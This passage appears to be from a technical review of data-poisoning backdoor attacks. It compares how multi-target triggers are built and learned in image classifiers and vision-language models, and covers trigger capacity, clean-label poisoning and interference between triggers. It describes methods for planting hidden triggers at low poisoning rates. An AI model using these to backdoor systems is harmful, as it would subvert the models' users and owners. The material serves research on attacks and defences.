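The figure of 50 triggers may also overstate how much the network has to learn. Hou and colleagues chose real pictures of the target class because they expected the network to generalise to them. If it does, it may learn one association per class instead of ten, such as a link between faint traces of a ship and the label "ship". Other ship pictures might then work as triggers too. The experiment shows that the attacker has many usable triggers, but it is weak evidence that a network can store 50 unrelated patches.

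### Unrelated patches and a learned trigger generator

The most direct design gives every class a patch of its own with no relation to the others. Doan and colleagues built this attack, which they call PatchMT, as a baseline for their own method, Marksman. In Marksman, a second network generates the triggers. It takes a picture x and a target class c and produces a faint pattern g(c, x), which the attacker adds to the picture:

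T(c, x) = x + g(c, x).

The two networks train together. The classifier learns to label clean pictures correctly and altered pictures as class c, while the generator learns to produce patterns that the current classifier will assign to c. The attacker thus adapts the triggers to what the classifier can easily distinguish, rather than forcing it to learn an arbitrary set of patches.

The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy, in per cent, with every class as a target.

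| Dataset | Classes | PatchMT, 10% poisoning | PatchMT, 50% poisoning | Marksman, 10% poisoning | Clean accuracy without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 29.8 / 97.5 | 99.6 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.7 / 93.3 | 99.0 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 94.3 | 94 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 37.6 / 95.8 | 99.3 / 94.3 | 99.7 / 97.9 | 99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.3 / 57.7 | 95.1 / 52.7 | 99.9 / 57.5 | 58 |

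At 10% poisoning, the patches mostly failed. At 50% they worked, but clean accuracy on the three larger tasks fell by about five points, enough for a careful user to notice. Marksman had neither problem. Doan and colleagues conclude that repeating an ordinary patch attack for each class is an impractical way to target every class.

The ImageNet-1K experiment contradicts the general claim that separate patches are impractical. Schneider and colleagues obtained their 100% success with unrelated patches for 1,000 classes at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, or eight stamped photographs per class. PatchMT did no better than chance on Tiny-ImageNet at the 10% rate, with about 50 stamped images per class. Patch design may explain much of the gap. The ImageNet patches were grids of thirty randomly coloured squares, so any two of them differed in many places. Doan and colleagues describe theirs only as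 different patterns for different classes. Image size and training also differed. PatchMT therefore shows only that some sets of patches are hard to learn.

Marksman's attacker controls training, but Doan and colleagues also tested whether a finished generator could poison data for someone else's network. They froze the generator, used it to alter training images, and trained new classifiers on those images. The attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.5% on GTSRB, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. So the attacker must control some training run to make the generator, but not necessarily the victim's.

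Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, nevertheless treat Marksman as requiring control of the victim's training, and propose a method for an attacker who lacks that control but knows the victim's architecture. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier on clean data and uses it to compute, for each picture, a faint change that moves the picture towards the chosen class. Poisoned training data then strengthens the link between such changes and the target labels.

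### Patches as codes

Unrelated patches are inefficient because the network learns nothing about the other targets from an image stamped for one target. Schneider and colleagues avoid this by giving similar classes similar patches, and they call the result a universal backdoor.

The patch is a grid of black and white squares that forms a binary code. Ten squares give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patches, enough for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to have its own. An attacker could assign patches to classes in any order, but the assignment affects how much poisoned data the attack needs. In the invented example below, 1 stands for white and 0 for black.

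| Target class | Ten squares |
|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Persian cat | 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Fire engine | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 |

The codes for the two cats differ in one square, while those for the tabby and the fire engine differ in eight. Suppose a white first square appears mostly in the codes of animals and a black one mostly in the codes of objects. Every stamped image with an animal as its target then helps the network learn that a white first square suggests an animal. With two stamped images per class, there are 2,000 in total, so if about half the codes have a white first square, the network has about 1,000 examples of that square but only two of the complete Persian cat patch. If it has learned from other classes what each of the ten squares indicates, it can combine that information to identify "Persian cat" without learning that patch separately.

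Schneider and colleagues derive the meanings from a publicly available image classifier instead of choosing them by hand. They compute the classifier's internal features for sample pictures from every class, then use linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to compress these features to the few directions that best separate the classes. For each direction, a class gets a 1 if its average lies above the overall average and a 0 otherwise. Similar classes fall on the same side in most directions, so they get similar codes.

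The experiments used thirty squares, which together covered 3.8% of the photograph. The attacker could alter training images and labels but had no access to the victim's network or training process. The table compares the success, in per cent, of these related patches with that of unrelated grids of random colours in the same position. The runs with more than 1,000 classes used larger subsets of ImageNet and a larger network.

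| Classes | Stamped images | Poisoning rate | Stamped images per class | Related patches | Unrelated patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.73 | 99.98 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 0.22% | 3 | 91.75 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.15% | 2 | 47.31 | 0.02 |

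Unrelated patches either worked almost perfectly or not at all, and in these runs they worked only with at least six stamped images per class. On ImageNet-1K, the network learned them only after about 70 passes through the training data, when it had begun to overfit, or memorise individual training images. Stopping training earlier would have prevented the backdoor. The network learned the related patches gradually, alongside the ordinary task, so stopping early enough to prevent them would also have reduced clean accuracy considerably.

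With the related patches, clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K was about 68.9%, against 68.49% for a network trained on clean data.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether poison for one class helps others. They gave each of 100 classes a single stamped image and spread the rest of the poison over the other 900. As they increased the amount in those 900 classes, attack success on the 100 rose from almost nothing to over 70%. Even when they put 4,500 stamped images into only 100 other classes, success on the barely poisoned ones was 67.72%. Unrelated patches showed no such effect, although they too were grids of squares, so the codes have to follow the similarity between classes.

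Checking only the images of a few sensitive classes therefore offers little protection, because an attacker who wants pictures to pass as one of those classes can place nearly all the poison in other classes. Because every class is a target, the backdoor is also hard to find with detectors that look for one unusual class.

Related codes are less effective than unrelated patches once poison is plentiful. At 0.62% poisoning on ImageNet-1K, related codes reached 95.7%, while unrelated patches reached 100%. Thirty squares allow more than a billion codes, but the attacker can't assign them freely, because the features of each class determine its code. Very similar classes can end up with identical codes, which then don't indicate which class the attacker wants. The results for individual classes fit this explanation. With 2,000 stamped images, the median success rate across classes was 98.0%,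 but the mean was only 81.0%, and at least one class had a rate of zero. Longer codes would separate more classes, but Schneider and colleagues expect them to need more poison.

The paper's abstract describes control of a model with up to 6,000 classes at 0.15% poisoning, but more than half of the attempts with 6,000 classes failed.

### Hiding the codes

In March 2026, Lin and colleagues published IU, a successor to the universal backdoor with invisible triggers. They start from the same kind of binary codes, with 50 positions instead of 30, but don't draw the codes on the pictures. Instead, they connect classes with similar codes in a graph, and a graph neural network turns the graph into one faint noise pattern per class. Connected classes influence each other's patterns, which is meant to preserve the sharing between related targets. As in the original attack, the attacker controls only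 the training data and uses a public classifier to design the triggers.

On ImageNet-1K, attack success was 72.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 85.8% at 0.39%. It passed 90% only at 0.62%, where different parts of the paper report 91.3% and 93.8%. The abstract cites success of up to 91.3% and poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but these figures come from different runs. Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%, the same as without a backdoor.

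Lin and colleagues compare IU with a version of the universal backdoor that blends the code over the whole photograph. That version reached only 0.4% success at the lowest poisoning rate, while the black-and-white patch reached 80.1%. IU's trigger is much harder to see than the patch, but IU doesn't need fewer poisoned images.

When Lin and colleagues also removed the connections between classes, the attack's success rate at 0.62% poisoning fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. For a stronger noise pattern, it fell only from 93.1% to 83.9%. Sharing between classes therefore matters most when each trigger is faint and hard to learn on its own. Too many connections also reduced success, presumably because the patterns for different targets became too similar.

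On CIFAR-10, IU succeeded only 23.3% of the time at 0.16% poisoning and 72.0% at 0.62%. The lower rate gives each class eight stamped images, whereas on ImageNet-1K two per class were enough for 72.0% success. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to CIFAR-10's ten classes being too few to reinforce one another. This seems to be a problem mainly for faint triggers, since the original universal backdoor, which has a conspicuous trigger, succeeded more than 99% of the time when Yin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 0.62%. That rate gives about 31 stamped images per class, which may be enough for a model to learn a conspicuous trigger without help from other classes.

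### Keeping the labels correct

The attacks described so far usually change the labels of the poisoned images, so someone who looks at the training set can find pictures of cats labeled "truck". Yin and colleagues designed FFCBA, which they presented at ACM Multimedia in October 2025, to target every class without false labels. They add the ship trigger only to pictures of ships, the dog trigger only to pictures of dogs, and so on.

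This makes the backdoor harder to learn. A network can already identify a picture of a ship by its ordinary features, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the loss. Yin and colleagues extended two earlier single-target clean-label attacks to several targets, and the extended versions succeeded only 11.13% and 15.3% of the time. They instead made the trigger a stronger sign of the class than the picture itself. A generator network produces noise that a clean classifier strongly associates with the target class, and the victim's network learns to rely on this noise during training.

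FFCBA has two versions, which train the generator differently. FSBA adds disturbances to pictures from each class and trains the generator to make the classifier recognise them again. This is quick, but works reliably only if the attacker knows roughly which architecture the victim will use. FMBA first trains the generator to make pictures from other classes look like the target class to the classifier, then refines it on pictures from the target class. With FMBA, the attacker needs to control only the data.

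With a poisoning rate of 0.4% and a ResNet18 victim model, both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, the 90 animal classes and the 100 ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points in each case. When the victim's architecture differed from the one the attacker had used to train the generator, FSBA's success rate dropped as low as 62.1%, while FMBA's stayed above 99%.

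Some of this success comes from the noise itself rather than the backdoor. Yin and colleagues applied FMBA's noise to networks trained without poisoned data, and the networks still predicted the intended class 27% to 30% of the time on the 100 ImageNet classes. A black-and-white square does not have this effect on a clean network. IU's noise may also have some effect without poisoning, because Lin and colleagues also optimise it to mislead a clean classifier.

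### Which triggers are visible stamps

Only three of these designs use a visible patch. The table lists the largest number of targets in the tests above, including tests where success was low.

| Attack | What selects the target | Most targets tested | What the attacker must control | Visible stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-N | Strength of the change in one square | 100 | Training data | Yes |
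| N-to-N | Colour channel of a hidden message | 3 | Training data | No |
| M-to-N | Hidden picture of the target class | 5 | Training data | No |
| PatchMT | Separate patch for each class | 200 | Training data | Yes |
| Marksman | Pattern from a trained generator | 200 | Training process | No |
| Universal backdoor, patch version | Black-and-white code | 6,000 | Training data | Yes |
| IU | Faint noise based on class codes | 1,000 | Training data | No |
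| FFCBA | Noise with features of the target class | 100 | Training data (FSBA also needs the architecture) | No |

The blended universal backdoor is visible too, but it colours the whole photograph and so is not a local stamp.

An invisible trigger helps an attacker hide poisoned images from a person who inspects the training set, but it can be a disadvantage at test time. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that Marksman's attacker has to add the pattern digitally before the picture reaches the classifier. The thief at the office door usually can't do that, because the camera belongs to someone else. The thief could wear a printed patch instead, but One-to-N would be less dependable in front of a camera, because lighting and camera settings change the brightness that selects the target. A grid of black and white squares should survive these changes better, but Schneider and colleagues tested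 it only on digital images.

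## How many triggers one network can learn

Schneider and colleagues gave each of 1,000 ImageNet classes its own working patch in one network. Doan and colleagues planted ten patches in a CIFAR-10 network at a 10% poisoning rate, and those worked less than half the time. The number of triggers alone can't explain the difference, so attackers must reach some other limit as they add more.

The number of poisoned examples may limit how many triggers a network can learn. At a fixed poisoning rate, each new trigger leaves fewer stamped images for the others, until there are too few of each for the network to learn. If this is the limit, adding stamped images will help the same network learn the same triggers.

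The number of weights in a network may limit how many triggers it can learn. Each backdoor needs some weights to detect its trigger and change the predicted class, and the ordinary task needs weights too. If so, a larger network could learn more triggers, and too many triggers would reduce a network's accuracy on clean images.

The triggers may also become too alike. A 3×3 block of black and white pixels has only 2⁹ = 512 versions, many of which differ by a single pixel. If the network confuses two patches, the attack still works as long as both lead to the same target class. So if similarity limits how many triggers a network can learn, triggers that fail with separate target classes will work with a shared one.

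### Ten triggers at once

The main experiment on this question is in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, which Li and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025. They drew a random set of training images, split it into ten equal parts, and added a different trigger to the images in each part. They then trained the network on all ten parts together, an arrangement they call parallel poisoning.

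Only three of the ten triggers are small local marks: a single pixel, the checkerboard patch from *BadNets*, and a patch called Trojan. Five change the whole picture, for example with a wave pattern or a photo filter. The last two vary from image to image. Dynamic is the generated trigger of Nguyen and Tran, and the other slightly warps the picture. This variety probably makes the triggers easier to tell apart than ten checkerboards would be.

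On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and two vision transformers (ViT-Small and ViT-Base), which cut a picture into tiles and learn how the tiles relate to one another. They trained the convolutional networks from scratch but started the transformers from publicly available weights. They also tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base on ImageNet-20, a set of 26,000 photographs in 20 classes.

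With one shared target class, the ten triggers in a single ResNet-18 had an average success rate of 97.95%. Ten separate networks with one trigger each averaged 97.96%. Clean accuracy was 92.88% for the single network and averaged 93.11% for the ten separate networks.

The comparison favoured the single-trigger networks, because each had 5,000 images stamped with its one trigger (the whole 10% budget), while the shared network had only 500 per trigger. The ten triggers still worked as well as the single ones, which suggests that 500 images per trigger were already plenty.

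The match is a little less exact than the averages imply. The wave pattern did 7.2 percentage points better in the shared network than alone, probably by chance, while the other nine triggers lost 0.8 points on average. There is still no sign that ten triggers came close to the capacity of a ResNet-18, but the shared target made the task easier because the network didn't have to distinguish between the triggers.

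### Dividing the poison

Li and colleagues then reduced the total poisoning rate while keeping all ten triggers. At 0.2%, the attacker can stamp 0.002 × 50,000 = 100 images, so each trigger gets ten, or about one per source class. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, over the ten triggers and the four CIFAR-10 networks. The last column is for the All2Random mode, which most likely gives each trigger its own fixed target.

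| Total rate | Stamped images | Per trigger | Per trigger and source class | Shared target | Next-class rule | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 98.50 | 88.04 | 86.40 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 5 | 82.93 | 38.43 | 65.67 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 25 | 2.5 | 63.99 | 15.39 | 41.16 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 33.25 | 2.97 | 23.28 |

Every row has the same networks and the same triggers, and those networks learned all ten triggers when they had enough examples, so having too few parameters or triggers that are too similar can't explain the fall. Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 96.2% throughout.

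Success drops most under the next-class rule. At a 1% rate, it is 44 points lower than with a shared target, because the network has to learn ten associations from the same 50 images per trigger. At 0.2%, success falls below the 10% that random guessing would give, because a network that hasn't learned a trigger gives the image its true label, which never counts as a success under this rule.

The number of examples needed also varies between triggers. With a shared target and ten images each, the Dynamic trigger succeeded 90.28% of the time and a smooth whole-image pattern 1.81%. The checkerboard patch reached 100% with 50 images, 96.38% with 25 and 42.83% with ten. If 25 images are enough for such a patch, poisoning 10% of the training images would be enough for about 200 such patches, provided they don't interfere with one another. Li and colleagues did not test that many.

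Their single-trigger networks were all trained at the full 10%, so they don't show how well one trigger would work alone with ten or 50 images. As a rough comparison, the single white square of Wang and colleagues succeeded 43.8% of the time under the next-class rule, with about ten images per source class. The checkerboard reached 65.5% with five images per source class, in a network with nine other triggers. The networks and patches differ, and pre-training may have helped the transformers, but the other triggers don't seem to have weakened the checkerboard much.

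Patches needed more poisoned examples on the larger ImageNet-20 photographs. With a shared target and a total poisoning rate of 10%, the checkerboard succeeded on 90.2% of images in the ResNet-50 and 97.9% in the ViT-Base, but at 1% it succeeded on only 6.2% and 9.3%. The Trojan patch reached only 18.6% and 43.9% even at 10%. These figures look noisy, because the checkerboard reached 70.3% in the ViT-Base at 1% with random targets, although a shared target should be at least as easy to learn.

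### When the network can't tell triggers apart

In the random-target column, success at a 10% rate is 12 points lower than with a shared target. Two triggers account for nearly all the difference. The checkerboard succeeded 51.61% of the time, and a trigger that Li and colleagues describe as an adversarially perturbed version of it succeeded 41.76%. The other eight averaged 96.3%.

If a network can't distinguish two triggers that have different targets, each should work about half the time, which is roughly what happened with the two checkerboards. When they shared a target, both worked on more than 99% of images. Increasing the number of images per trigger from 50 to 500 improved each of the other eight triggers but made no difference to the checkerboards, because they were too similar.

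A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) simulated many attackers who independently poisoned one dataset, each using a different pattern of randomly coloured pixels. With 100 attackers on CIFAR-10, stamped images made up about half of the training data, far more than a real attacker could supply. Average attack success was 20.4% when the attackers split evenly among five target classes and 99.8% when all 100 chose the same class.

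Both cases had the same number of triggers, so the network had enough capacity to respond to all 100. The lower figure is also close to 20%, the success rate of a network that detects a trigger but cannot identify it and picks one of the five targets at random. In another run, 40 attackers chose one class and 20 chose each of three others. Picking targets at random in those proportions would succeed 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of the time, and the measured average was 30.8%.

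Datta and Shadbolt doubt that similarity between the patterns fully explains the result, because success with separate targets stayed low no matter how much the patterns differed. One test used orthogonal patterns, which are as different as possible by a standard geometric measure. With 100 attackers, success was only 10.0% with five targets and 23.8% with one. But these networks still gave the true label to 58% or 59% of stamped images, so they had mostly not learned to react to the patterns. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have told the patterns apart.

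A network can tell many more triggers apart when they are designed to be distinct. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a defence in which the owner of a network plants triggers in it. An attacker who searches for a small change that would fool the network then tends to find one of the planted triggers, which the owner can recognise. Each trigger is a set of five 3×3 squares scattered over the image, with colours sampled separately for each square.

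One of the networks recognised the faces of 1,283 people and had a trigger for each of them. The developers tuned the triggers and the training until the success rate exceeded 97%, and reported that adding more triggers did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Training the face network took 30 passes through the data instead of 20. Because the developers owned the network, they could make as many stamped examples as they liked, whereas an attacker who only poisons data would have fewer.

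### Larger and smaller networks

If a network's parameter count limited how many triggers it could learn, larger networks should learn several triggers better. The table compares Li and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 networks under the next-class rule, at a total poisoning rate of 10%. The parameter counts are approximate and are for the standard version of each network.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Average success of ten triggers (%) |
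|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 2 million | 92.96 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 90.66 | 78.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 98.26 | 93.8 |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 98.54 | 93.6 |

Attack success follows clean accuracy rather than network size, as expected under a rule that requires the network to recognise the picture. MobileNet-V2 did better than a ResNet-18 with about five times as many parameters, and quadrupling the size of the transformer made no difference. With a shared target, where recognition doesn't matter, all four networks averaged between 97.9% and 98.9%.

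Datta and Shadbolt tested a much wider range of network sizes, from 15,722 parameters to 128.8 million. With five attackers, average success was below 40% in every network and varied little with size. An 8,000-fold increase in parameters would surely have helped if the problem had been too few parameters. But because every network failed for some other reason, the test can't show how many easily learned triggers each could have held.

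A network's size may matter more when examples are scarce. Lin and colleagues, whose faint triggers cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, also tested them on a ResNet-50, which is about twice the size of a ResNet-18. With two stamped images per class, the ResNet-50 reached 79.35% success and the ResNet-18 reached 72.0%. With eight per class, the ResNet-50 reached 93.75%, at most about two and a half points above the ResNet-18, which reached only 94.4% even with eleven. The larger network seems to have learned more from each example when there were few, perhaps because its features were better, but it had little or no advantage with more examples.

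Very small networks can have too few parameters to learn a backdoor easily. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports that a single backdoor was harder to insert into a thin network. In another model, insertion was easy when the main layers were at least 100 units wide and harder when they were narrower. The small models also did worse at their ordinary tasks. These backdoors depended on rare, unusual inputs instead of a stamp, and such inputs are probably harder to learn. In Datta and Shadbolt's experiments with a single attacker, however, smaller networks learned the trigger better than larger ones.

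### A conflicting result

An earlier study, *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), appears to show that even two triggers are too many for one network. Each attacker again had a pattern of random pixels, and the network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Attackers | Average attack success | Clean accuracy |
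|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 89.4 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 88.6 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 79.2 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 74.5 |

Li and colleagues used the same network design and dataset, and lost almost nothing with ten triggers. The number of examples per trigger doesn't explain the disagreement, because it was similar in both studies. Li and colleagues used 500 per trigger. In the 2021 study, the attackers together supplied 60% of the data and stamped a fifth of their images, so each of ten attackers had roughly 500 to 600 stamped images. Confusion between targets can't be the whole reason either, because five attackers who all chose "bird" succeeded only 3% to 18% of the time.

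The patterns may have been too weak. Under the study's settings, each one changed at most about 4% of the pixels, and a pattern that sparse may need thousands of examples before a network learns it. Datta and Shadbolt's later results fit this explanation. Five attackers with one shared target averaged 38% when their patterns covered 15% of the image, and 94% when the patterns covered 55%. If a network can't learn the patterns, the stamped images act as ordinary pictures with wrong labels, which could explain the loss of clean accuracy.

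The 2021 results are inconsistent. Four attackers with the same settings and the shared target "bird" averaged 13% in one experiment and 48% in another. The loss of clean accuracy did not recur on CIFAR-10 in the later study, where accuracy was 84.5% with one attacker and 84.6% with a hundred. But accuracy fell from 95.4% to 71.9% on STL-10, which has far fewer labelled images.

A success is stronger evidence about capacity than a failure. One ResNet-18 with ten working triggers proves that a ResNet-18 can learn ten, but a network may fail to learn triggers for many reasons unrelated to capacity.

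### Capacity in theory

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a formal definition of the room for backdoors. Let H be the set of all classifiers that a network can become with some choice of weights, and let h\* be the classifier that labels ordinary images correctly. For simplicity, they assume only two classes. H can memorise k extra sets if there are k sets of images X₁, …, X_k, with no image in common, such that for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k some classifier in H

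- gives the label b_i to every image in X_i, and
- agrees with h\* on ordinary images with probability 1.

Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a class of models as the largest k for which there are k disjoint sets of inputs, X_1 to X_k, that the models can label in any combination while still classifying ordinary data correctly. For patch triggers, X_i contains the images stamped with patch i. They prove that if the capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own patch. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor of the kind they consider can succeed.

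A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, has room for triggers when some pixels are unused in ordinary images. Suppose 100 of the 784 pixels in a digit image are black in every ordinary picture. An attacker can set the weights on those pixels to any values without affecting the classifier's output on ordinary images. In general, if images have d pixels but ordinary ones vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. If ordinary images fill the whole space of possible inputs, there are no unused directions and the capacity is zero.

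Manoj and Blum also prove that the capacity can't exceed the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For networks with millions of weights, this number can be in the millions, so the bound is of little use for ten or even a thousand patches. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the results on capacity.

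The theory also explains why the number of poisoned images matters more than the poisoning rate. In Manoj and Blum's theorems, the number of stamped images that guarantees success doesn't depend on how many clean images the training set contains, so with enough clean data the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily small. But this number grows with the VC dimension, so for a large network it is far higher than the 25 images that were enough for the checkerboard patch.

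The theorems show that suitable weights exist and that a learner with the lowest possible training error will find a working backdoor. They do not describe how quickly ordinary training learns a particular patch, which most of the experiments measure.

### No measured ceiling

None of these experiments shows the largest number of patches that a network of a given size can learn. The highest number of unrelated patches that worked was 2,000, in the ImageNet experiments of Schneider and colleagues. Their attempt with 4,000 probably failed because there were too few examples, not because the network was too small, since related patches worked for as many classes in a network of the same size.

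Some backdoors do reach a limit quickly. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is the hardware that runs the network rather than a patch. The attacker picks images and adjusts the weights so that each image lies very close to the boundary between two classes. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack became ineffective with more. The chosen images have nothing in common, so each needs its own adjustment, and these adjustments conflict with one another and with the network's ordinary task. A patch avoids this conflict because the network can learn one feature that works on every image.

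Li and colleagues stopped at ten triggers. The 2021 study went up to 100, but it divided a fixed pool of data among the attackers, so each added trigger also left fewer examples for the others. Finding the maximum number of patches a network can learn would require adding patches while keeping them equally distinct and the number of stamped images per patch constant. Repeating the test with networks of different sizes would show whether that maximum depends on the number of parameters.

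## When triggers resemble or follow one another

Triggers interfere with each other when training a network on one changes how well another works. In overwriting, an earlier trigger weakens after someone trains in a later one. In cross-activation, one trigger activates another trigger's backdoor. Similar triggers with different target classes compete because the network can assign an image only one label.

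Cross-activation and competition can both occur because a network doesn't distinguish between two trigger patches. Each patch then activates the other's backdoor, which harms the attack only when the patches have different target classes.

### One trigger after another

Besides training ten triggers at once, Li and colleagues trained triggers into a ResNet-18 one at a time on CIFAR-10, with ten passes through the data for each. At every stage they started from the original dataset and stamped some images with only the newest trigger, so the training set contained no examples of the earlier triggers.

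The single-pixel trigger, which came first, had a success rate of 91.85% after its own stage, 40.95% after the checkerboard patch and 2.48% after the Trojan patch. Almost all the triggers weakened in this way, and some later triggers overwrote earlier ones even at poisoning rates of 0.2% or 0.5%.

During the later stages, the loss doesn't reward the network for responding to the pixel, so training can change the weights that produced the response. Networks also lose ordinary skills when they are trained on a new task (catastrophic forgetting). The response to the pixel might therefore have weakened even without new triggers. Training a copy of the network for ten more passes over only clean images could test this. In the closest evidence available, Li and colleagues took a network with all ten triggers and trained it further on 500 clean images. The pixel's success rate fell only from 94.83%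 to 88.51%, which suggests that the later triggers matter, but 500 images are only 1% of the training set.

Adding a backdoor doesn't have to weaken the others. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes backdoors that make a face-recognition network fail on chosen people, without using a patch. The attacker edits the weights directly instead of training the network further. The paper reports that with ten such backdoors in one network, each had a success rate of at least 96.39%, within 1.01 percentage points of its rate when installed alone.

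### A trigger that recovered

The checkerboard patch, second in the sequence, weakened and then recovered. The table gives its success after several stages.

| Latest trigger in training | Checkerboard success (%) |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 100 |
| Trojan patch | 100 |
| Whole-image noise | 100 |
| Perturbed checkerboard | 56 |
| Smooth whole-image pattern | 45 |
| Dynamic (generated for each image) | 100 |
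| Photo filter | 38.51 |

Li and colleagues attribute the recovery to cross-activation, because the checkerboard, Trojan and Dynamic triggers have similar pixel patterns. Training on Dynamic would then also strengthen the response to the checkerboard. This explanation requires the two triggers to share a target class, since otherwise the checkerboard would produce Dynamic's label and count as a failure. Similarity doesn't explain every result, however. The perturbed checkerboard resembles the plain one most closely, yet the plain one fell to 56% after training on the perturbed one.

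The table also depends on how one reads the original grid of training triggers against test triggers, because the paper's caption and discussion disagree about it. On the other reading, these figures describe a single network at the checkerboard stage, tested with seven triggers. Whole-image noise would then have activated the checkerboard's backdoor every time, before the network had trained on that noise. The discussion's list should also have included the single pixel's 40.95%, but it omits that figure and includes the lower 38.51%. The reading used in the table is therefore more likely.

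The results for Trojan and Dynamic support cross-activation whichever way they are read. After training on one of the two triggers, the other had a success rate of 93.66%, and with the roles reversed the rate was 79.18%. The Trojan stage came first, so one of these figures must be Dynamic's success rate before the network was trained on Dynamic. Testing the triggers on a network without a backdoor would still be useful, because some optimised patterns can fool clean networks too.

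### Two checkerboards with different targets

The two checkerboards were the exceptions when Li and colleagues trained ten triggers at once with random targets, with success rates of 51.61% and 41.76%. The sum of these figures is more informative than either alone. Suppose the network treats both checkerboards as the same mark, and answers with the first one's target on a share p of images and the second one's target on the rest. Then

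success of the first + success of the second = p + (1 − p) = 100%,

whatever the value of p. If the network could separate the triggers, the sum would approach 200%. If it had not learned to react to them, the sum would usually be much lower than 100%.

The measured sum averages 93.4% and lies between roughly 90% and 96% on all four architectures. With a tenth of the poisoned images, it is still 91.7%. The network therefore seems to detect a checkerboard but not tell which version it is. This is an inference, because a success rate doesn't show which wrong label the network gave when the attack failed. A direct check would count how often the plain checkerboard produces the perturbed version's target, and vice versa.

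The inference also assumes that each trigger had its own fixed target. The paper's formula is unclear on this point, but the scores support the assumption. If Li and colleagues had drawn a new target class for each image and counted any wrong label as a success, confusion between the two checkerboards would not have lowered either score.

Neither trigger is hard to learn in itself, since both work well when confusing the two does no harm. The networks apparently failed to use the extra noise in the perturbed version, which could distinguish it.

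### Confusion in vision-language models

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this confusion directly in vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. Each trigger was meant to make the model describe its own target concept. They counted how often this happened and how often the model described a different trigger's target.

The table gives their results, as percentages, for the model LLaVA-1.5 on Flickr-30K, a collection of captioned photographs. For attacks with several targets, the first number is the success rate and the second is the confusion rate.

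| Triggers | One target | Two targets | Four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave patterns | 93.00 | 51.10 / 45.40 | 27.93 / 69.43 |
| Reflections | 97.90 | 67.95 / 29.00 | 48.23 / 50.25 |
| Blended patterns | 99.80 | 95.45 / 4.50 | 92.35 / 7.43 |
| MTAttack | 99.90 | 98.45 / 1.55 | 98.13 / 1.85 |

With wave patterns, the model described one of the attacker's targets about 97% of the time, but it chose the right target only slightly more often than chance, which is 50% with two targets and 25% with four. The model had learned to give a false description when a wave pattern was present, but not which description went with which pattern. The two checkerboards suggest the same behaviour in image classifiers.

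MTAttack reduces the confusion by designing all the triggers together so that images with different triggers have clearly different features inside the model. The blended patterns did fairly well without this step, so several targets need not cause severe confusion if the triggers are distinct enough.

### When another trigger helps

A second trigger can also make the first easier to learn. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, put up to seven attacks into one dataset, each with its own target and stamped images. On the GTSRB traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone and more than 90% alongside the other attacks.

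Alex and colleagues hypothesize that this improvement occurred because a patch in the same corner taught the network to use that part of the picture, which made the pixel easier to learn. Confusion between triggers can't explain the improvement, because mistaking the pixel for another trigger would produce the wrong target. Moving the patch to another corner would test the hypothesis, since the pixel should then lose most of its advantage if they are right.

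In the sequential experiment, by contrast, the pixel trigger's success rate fell by more than half after the checkerboard stage. The two experiments used different datasets and training, and they also differed in the examples available to the network. Alex and colleagues kept images with the pixel in the training set throughout, so their network could share features between the two triggers while still linking the pixel to its target class.

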